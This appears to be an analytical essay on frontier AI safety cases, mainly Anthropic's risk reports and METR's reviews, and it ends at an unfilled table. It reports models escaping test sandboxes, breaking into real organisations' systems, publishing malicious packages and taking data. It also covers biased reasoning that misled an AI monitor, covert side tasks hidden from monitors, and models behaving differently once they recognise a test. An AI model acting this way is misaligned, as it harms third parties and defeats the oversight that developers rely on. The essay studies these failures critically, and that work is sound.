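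If a model cannot cause some harm, neither its inclinations nor its users' matter. Anthropic used this argument about novel chemical and biological weapons in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, or give novices enough help to make one.

Anthropic has also argued from its models' inability that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a model's disposition to act against the intentions or rules its developer set. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage important work, such as safety research, in a way that later led to disaster. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) described Opus 4 as unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work,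 and as still making occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic.

The argument from inability did not last long. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives the task length as "hours or days". An argument from inability gets weaker with each more capable model, unlike a service record, which usually becomes better evidence as it grows.

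It is also hard to show what a model can't do, because a poor test result may only mean that the testers failed to get the model's best work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objected that the main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's independent abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* similarly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

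### Safeguards would stop it

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use a model and what it can access, and monitoring of what it does. They appeal for the same reason as the steel enclosure around the modified 787 battery, which protects the aircraft however often the cells fail. Developers can also test safeguards directly by having people or models attempt something harmful and counting how many attempts get through.

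For its April update, Anthropic separately estimated the risk that Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and the risk that the attempt would succeed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the safeguard argument down further, into four steps for harm that people could still reverse. The steps are that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, that Anthropic would notice at least one, and that it would then act in time. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 66 per cent chance that all four held.

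In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that staff who noticed a dangerous attempt would recognise it as one. Developers already see and tolerate minor misbehaviour, and a dangerous attempt might look much the same. The safeguards also have to improve as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview's skill at programming and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions.

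### Tests show no disposition to do it

A developer can also argue that a model would not do the harm even if it could. Anthropic bases this argument on an alignment assessment, which for Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders. The company found no evidence that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals across many kinds of interaction. It was less sure that the model would never adopt such a goal in a narrow set of situations, because detecting one depends on which situations the testers try.

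METR agreed with Anthropic's finding but pointed out that Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against the finding. Testers had seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in minor ways. Without a threshold set in advance, it is hard to know what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

### How the arguments fit together

Anthropic began writing these reports because of its safety policy. The policy required a positive case about misalignment once a model could automate enough of the company's research (Anthropic, 2026). The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but found this increasingly hard to show and wrote the report anyway. Since February 2026 the policy has required regular risk reports on all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally.

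The August report covers events up to 15 July and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. Most of them supply a value for some part of this product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm to expect if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies the formula to three kinds of misalignment and adds the results. One is misalignment it already knows about, where the first factor is high, so the reassurance has to come from the other two factors. Another is severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The most worrying kind is severe, unnoticed and pervasive, meaning it affects the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations.

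For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Thezvi thinks even that is too optimistic, since a developer that has missed such a problem has probably not protected itself against it. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the claim that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments in training misaligned models on purpose, its knowledge of how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment. The continuity argument takes up only a few pages of the 186-page report, but the claim depends heavily on it.

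The formula makes the argument easier to follow but doesn't provide values for its factors. Thezvi calls it an accounting identity, true by definition but of uncertain use when nobody knows how to measure them.

Other companies rely on the same kinds of argument. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework focuses on capability and safeguards. A model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

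### Earlier models did not do it

In the continuity argument, the developer first infers that earlier models had no dangerous goals, because they showed no sign of any in use. The developer then infers that the new model probably has none either, because its training was similar.

In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic listed Opus 4's similarity to earlier models as one of four supports for its conclusion, along with the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. Similarity also helped Anthropic rule out the possibility that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities. Anthropic's models had become more reliable gradually over several generations, so for Opus 4 to be faking its mistakes, models would have had to jump from real unreliability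 to being both highly reliable and able to hide it.

Anthropic left most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release out of its pilot report, because it wanted reasoning that it could apply to later models. Yet the company decided that the report also covered Opus 4.1 and not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both of which it had released before publishing the report.

The February 2026 reports give the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic wrote that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been consistently pursuing misaligned goals. It had seen none, so its training methods seemed to produce models without such goals. Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that Anthropic expected it to lack them too.

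Anthropic said that nobody could use this argument to declare all of its future models safe in advance. The argument depends on experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable, and on the absence of significant warning signs under close observation. It also fails if somebody has tampered with the training data, because a new model could then differ greatly from its predecessor even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

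Mythos Preview, released two months later, met those conditions less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Capability had increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" than before. It still thought the parts of development most relevant to alignment had changed little enough for the argument to provide some evidence.

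By August the argument had become claim 3.1, that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller increase than the jump to Mythos Preview.

| Report | Main model | Use of earlier models' record | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
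| October 2025 (pilot) | Opus 4 | One of four supports | Very low, not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Dangerous goals very unlikely because Opus 4.5 was so similar | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Some evidence, with less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" (claim 3.1) | Low |

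The rating last changed after cybersecurity incidents during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### METR's two uses of experience

METR agreed in its review of the February sabotage report that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it did not accept that Opus 4.5's behaviour provided strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because it judged the changes between the two models too large. It based this judgment on what Anthropic had privately told the reviewers about changes in scale and training, and on its own, very uncertain, measurements of the models' abilities. It wanted Anthropic to support the claim of similarity with evidence, such as earlier experiments in which comparable changes had made little difference to behaviour.

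METR classed this as a minor issue. It saw a bigger weakness in Anthropic's focus on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, because misalignment might also come from other stages.

Yet METR also relied on experience, writing that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. In its earlier review of the pilot report, METR also drew on experience with previous models when it judged that a kind of hidden, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning was unlikely in Opus 4.

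Discounting Opus 4.5's record while giving weight to Opus 4.6's is consistent, because Opus 4.6's weeks of public use are evidence about the model under review. An engineer assessing a proven-in-use claim would also prefer a record from the same configuration. Weeks of public use can help a developer decide whether to keep a model in service, but they come too late for the decision to release it. They also reveal only problems that appear quickly and that somebody reports.

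METR had good access for that review, including the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It had much less for the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who only read a report can check its reasoning, but they have to rely on the developer's account of what earlier models did.

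### Would the record count as proven in use?

Industrial standards require the system with the service record to have the same configuration as the new one, or at least require engineers to analyse every change. A new frontier model does not meet the stricter requirement, because retraining may change every part of the model.

An analysis of the changes would be the next best evidence, but no standard explains how to do one for a training run. Anthropic had increased reinforcement learning "by a large factor" for Opus 4.6 and still considered it similar to Opus 4.5. It reported that exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored had not become significantly more common, except when the model was operating a computer through its screen. That is relevant evidence, but it covers only one symptom of bad training. Outsiders can't fully check the April version of the argument because Anthropic redacted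 some material to protect its intellectual property.

OpenAI's study of simulated deployment provides some of the evidence METR asked for, since it found that the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted the next model's about as well as the simulation did. One release can therefore be a reasonable guide to the next for visible and fairly common misbehaviour. It is a poorer guide when a rate changes sharply, and sharp changes matter most for safety. Nobody has comparable figures for deliberate sabotage.

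The conditions of use also have to be comparable, and they change as models improve. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Opus 4's unreliability greatly limited how widely staff used it and what they let it do. Opus 4 therefore had few chances to sabotage important work, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a model would do with more freedom. Staff used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was worried about. Because the model had improved, the company was using it in conditions unlike those in which Opus 4 had built its record.

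A record without failures is useful only if somebody would have noticed the failures. Anthropic has better information than most manufacturers because it can store and search what its models do on its own systems, but it knows less about how other organisations use them. Even problems in its own transcripts can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

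A popular model answers an enormous number of requests, which helps show how that model behaves. This makes exposure look like the easiest condition to meet, but the continuity argument is about training methods, and every request to Opus 4.5 tests the product of a single training process. As evidence of what those methods will produce next, each earlier model is closer to one trial than to many.

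After ten well-behaved models, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has never failed gives about an 8 per cent chance that the next one is misaligned. Lowering that chance to 1 per cent would take 98 well-behaved models in a row. A claim that misalignment is "very unlikely" therefore has to rest mostly on evidence other than the number of earlier models. Anthropic doesn't rely on counting alone, and it says that none of its main claims about Opus 4.6 would be sufficient without the others.

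Each model's service record is also short in calendar time. Opus 4.5 was less than three months old when Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 was about two months old when the Mythos Preview update appeared. Anthropic considers the possibility that a misaligned model would act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months after release.

The continuity argument falls well short of a proven-in-use claim by these standards. It is closer to the argument from similarity that Downer attributes to aviation regulators. That argument worked because manufacturers changed their aircraft slowly, so a developer that wants to rely on similarity in the same way has to keep the changes from one model to the next small.

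### If a model can hide what it does

A misaligned model, unlike a faulty relief valve, might try to pass inspection if it had worked out that its developer would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic describes a model that decides "it cannot afford to risk getting caught" and so behaves well, or misbehaves only in ways nobody will notice. Its record would look the same as that of a safe model.

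A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can hide their goals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent chance that an earlier model has dangerous goals, and that 95 per cent of models with such goals would show signs of them in use. If no signs appear, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. But if half of all dangerous models can hide their goals completely, the same record lowers the chance only to about 5.5 per cent. If all of them can, the record is no evidence of safety and the chance stays at 10 per cent.

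Anthropic therefore has to argue that its models are bad at hiding misaligned goals. In the April update, its continuity argument began with the claim that models up to and including Opus 4.6 could not reliably conceal consistent misaligned goals across large amounts of use. In August, its first claim was that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to undermine its oversight on purpose. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

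Part of the evidence comes from a test in which a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without a monitor noticing. In 2025, Opus 4 always revealed the side task in its reasoning when it could reason at length before acting. By February 2026, Anthropic had found Opus 4.6 to be "significantly stronger than prior models" at subtly completing such tasks when told to. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three of the four main claims in Anthropic's February report, but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

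The argument also becomes harder to renew. In April, Anthropic needed to claim only that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 could not hide. Once Mythos Preview has successors, its record will be part of the evidence about them, but only informative if Mythos Preview could not hide either. A jump in capability therefore weakens the argument first because the new model is less like its predecessors, and again later because its own good behaviour is harder to interpret.

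Hiding also threatens several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose tests before release and monitoring of early use would each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if one dangerous model in twenty can hide well enough to get past both, about six in a hundred get through. The limitations Anthropic lists in the August report include the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities and dispositions change suddenly with scale.

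### Tests that a model can recognise

METR's main disagreement with the February report was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make its test behaviour unrepresentative. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including traps that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, but had not examined in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised them and behaved differently as a result.

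Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a hundred suitable situations when it believes they are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, it will almost certainly misbehave in some of them. If it recognises 99 per cent, only ten tests provide any evidence, and the model has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten. GPT-5.2 identified conventional tests about that reliably in OpenAI's study.

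Many models recognise tests and behave the same way regardless, so test awareness alone is not a sign of misalignment. Anthropic argues in the August report that this awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Thezvi replies that the effect should be larger if the model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has a reason to behave well when watched. This is a good objection because the assessment is supposed to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. It should be judged by how a dangerous model would perform on it, and an average over harmless models could be misleading.

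A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also questions how reliably Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview would have detected consistent misalignment. Its author doesn't consider the assessment critical yet, because models of that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even without considering the test results. That judgement must rest on other evidence, and experience with earlier models is one of the few sources available.

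### Borrowed requests and reference models

OpenAI's simulated deployment replays past conversations to a new model, which reduces the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. The continuity argument relies on an older model's record in past use, whereas this method observes the new model itself. However, because the conversations still come from past use, they reveal little about the model's newest abilities.

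The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives a formal role to similarity with an earlier model. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a particular risk if it compares well with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model's design and behaviour well.

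For a new model to pass this comparison, its developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. The model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. A model that qualifies can, for example, be exempt from the usual independent external evaluation.

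These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's version of the continuity argument, which allows the new model to be more capable than the old one. Mythos Preview's much higher scores would make it hard to use Opus 4.6 as its reference for any risk that grows with ability. But the code is more lenient than the EU's railway rules, which require a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use. Under the code, a reference model can qualify through its assessment alone. If that assessment missed a hidden disposition, comparing benchmark scores is unlikely to find it in the next model.

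### Release in stages

A developer can also build a record gradually. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its own staff, then to a small group of outside customers, but did not offer it for general use. It later released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use. Axios reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of its Astra model.

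Restricting access at first makes sense for misuse, because fewer people can ask the model for help with a weapon and the developer can watch the early users closely. But a limited release also produces a smaller and less varied record, which is weaker evidence of what will happen when everyone has access.

For misalignment, the first stage of a model's use has the most at stake, and it begins when the model has no record. Engineers normally introduce a new system under mild conditions first, as the FAA did when it let twin-engine aircraft fly gradually further from an airport. But the harms Anthropic worries about most in its reports are sabotage of safety research, tampering with the training of later models and escape from its control. A model has its best opportunities for these inside the company, where it is used first. Anthropic says in the August report that catastrophic harm from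 external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

Anthropic has started to review models before deploying them internally. It held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely, and its August report includes a section on such reviews. In a day, testers can run many conversations in parallel, which may expose a common fault, but they cannot observe a fault that takes longer to appear, such as a model that misbehaves only after a week on the same project.

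In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait adds evidence only if people test the model or use it for other work in the meantime. If they do and nothing serious goes wrong, the company can use the formula for failure-free use to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that serious failures happen less often than about once in five days of that kind of use, but it would still have no record of the model doing capabilities research.

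## What did the incidents of 2026 show about these arguments?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. By the next day it had found three in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, which dated from January. Part of Anthropic's safety argument for its newer models was that it would probably have noticed warning signs in the older ones, but it had missed the January case for about seven months.

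### Four break-ins during tests

All four cases happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew about the connection. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

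| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget, having tried eight times to give up |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
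| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search quickly, and missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Staff found those transcripts while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The second search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

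The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers all runs. As in the earlier power grid example, a low overall rate can hide a high rate in the runs that matter, which here are those in which a model was stuck on its task and had an open connection.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been told that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models involved in the incidents found by then, stopped after identifying its target as real.

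According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the end of August the company had identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic called them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude had written.

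The best evidence of bias came from a test in which Anthropic showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It had described its surroundings as simulated in 72 per cent and did not address the question in the rest.

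This gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Anyone who trusted that prompt would have needed more evidence to conclude that a system was real. But Mythos 5 kept explaining the evidence away for well over a thousand actions. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable, then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

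### Changing the evidence and running it again

To find out what drove the models' actions, Anthropic used a method called resampling. Researchers take the transcript of an incident, cut it off just before an important decision, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue. They repeat this many times and compare how often the model takes the action with and without the change.

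Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of all reruns, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

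The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A single instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already recognised this. It acted against the company in roughly two-thirds of reruns with or without the proof. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the behaviour completely.

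The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had tentatively taken as a sign of progress in July, was probably luck. When researchers reran the decision, allowing up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50 per cent chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

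The design of the tests made matters worse. The research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the model with an impossible task. When researchers changed its instructions to let it quit without penalty if the test environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but a fault in the test software stopped it.

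Resampling reruns a model from partway through a transcript, so the model may simply be continuing the bad behaviour already there. In longer reruns, another AI model has to make up the outside systems' replies. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Rebuilding the situation from the beginning

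Anthropic also built new simulated tests and ran its models through them from the start. One was a capture-the-flag task that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another set of tests, models were given ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

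| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models in these tests, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in capture the flag they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The sandbox results look more like steady progress. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too finely, because the results depend on the setup of the automated auditor that runs the simulation.

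The rates are also hard to interpret. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Simulated runs can't reproduce the dangerous mistake in the real incidents, which was taking a real system for a simulated one.

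Safety researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but here the models seem to have behaved worse, because they treated harm in a simulation as acceptable. The incidents are a good reason not to dismiss bad test results on the grounds that the model knew it was in a simulation, since a model that attacks simulated systems will also attack real ones it mistakes for simulated. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one.

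### Incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In July Anthropic contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment, while the Claude models had used a connection that somebody had left open. The OpenAI case counts more heavily against containment, because the barrier was in place and the models got through it. Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

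Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight production models in it. None of them carried out the attack. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. If the simulation is a fair guide, the production models' avoidance of the attack depends on Anthropic keeping such flaws out of its training. In a review that spring, the company had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems that included exploitable scoring and broken tasks.

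On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, again without the usual safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic had by then found its first three incidents but had not yet published them. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters switched off, took the other two.

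The institute's result makes it harder to blame the four Claude incidents on a misconfigured test, because the connection in the institute's test was intentional. That test also involved models from two developers. In September, Anthropic had not yet done its planned alignment assessment of the institute's transcripts.

### What the safety argument lost

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had rated the model's alignment risk "very low". The company now says its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but they have since added one.

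The tests were also too insensitive to settle an important choice about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It released the version without those exercises, which employees found much more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

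Anthropic maintains that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment. Earlier system cards had described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, and the company found no hidden goals, coordination between models or attempts to conceal evidence in the four cases. A model that overreaches to finish its assigned task is a different problem from one that secretly works against its developer.

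But this helps the safety argument less than it might seem to. For misalignment Anthropic already knew about, its August report relied on the harm being small or the safeguards being good. Anthropic now says the incidents have changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failures can be, so at least the estimate of harm needs to be reassessed.

Anthropic also argues in its defence that the tests lacked the safeguards on its released products. It ran several of these safeguards on the transcripts of the three main incidents. The cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have stopped two. This is strong evidence for the safety of ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely anyway. It is weaker evidence for the safety of Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic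 supplies to selected partners without those cybersecurity filters.

One of Anthropic's systems for reviewing its models' work after the fact would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, flagging only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the AI monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's safety argument depends on noticing at least one of several dangerous attempts, but the same biased reasoning that excused this attack also misled the monitor, so the chances of missing each attempt are not independent.

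Thezvi had already questioned in August whether Anthropic would notice such incidents, since it found its first three only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The January case strengthens the objection. When Anthropic published its February report on Opus 4.6, it already had a transcript of an early version of the model breaking into an outsider's system, but nobody had recognised it as a problem. The transcript would not have refuted the report's main claim, which was about consistent dangerous goals. But it does show that a developer can report seeing no warning signs simply because nobody has looked in the right place.

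Anthropic has asked METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Their agreement, announced in September, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems as its own staff. This is far more access than METR had when it reviewed the August report, when it had only the document itself.

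### A higher rating from the same argument

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, between its two accounts of the incidents, and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic confirmed the change and attributed it to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

The new rating did not come from the argument itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The period the report covered had ended before any of the disclosures, and Anthropic had not yet read the UK institute's transcripts. A copy of Mythos 5 that reviewed the draft with access to internal documents wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

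Raising the rating was sensible. But if an argument still leads to "very low" and its writers no longer trust that answer, one of its claims is probably too strong. The September findings suggest it could be the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, or the claim that monitoring would probably catch a dangerous attempt. Thezvi thinks even the new rating is too low and leans towards "medium".

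### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards against misuse. To block help with biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests to a model and its replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without screening that could have stopped even a less capable attacker.

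The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so the record for those eleven months contained no flagged requests. Testing the filters would not have revealed the problem either, since a test measures how well a filter works when it is running.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from people whose job was to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testers, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is reasonably good evidence, though it depends on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous requests.

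Anthropic's February report, written while the filters were still off, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now raised the rating it gave then from "very low" to "low". Ai.rud.is identifies this as the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, which is separate from the misalignment rating. Anthropic also concluded from the discovery that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

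## Which of these failures would recur in safety cases for frontier models, and what would catch them?

Some of the mistakes that became known in 2026 had little to do with AI. Anthropic relied on a network it wrongly believed was closed and on filters that were turned off, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on fire suppression the aircraft did not have.

The industrial cases contain seven patterns of failure, and the table grades how closely each one matches what AI developers have published or disclosed. A strong parallel means a developer has already made essentially the same mistake, a partial parallel means it has made part of that mistake, and a weak parallel means there is little sign of the mistake so far. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they have published the most, so the grades can't be used to rank companies.

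| Pattern | Industrial case | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
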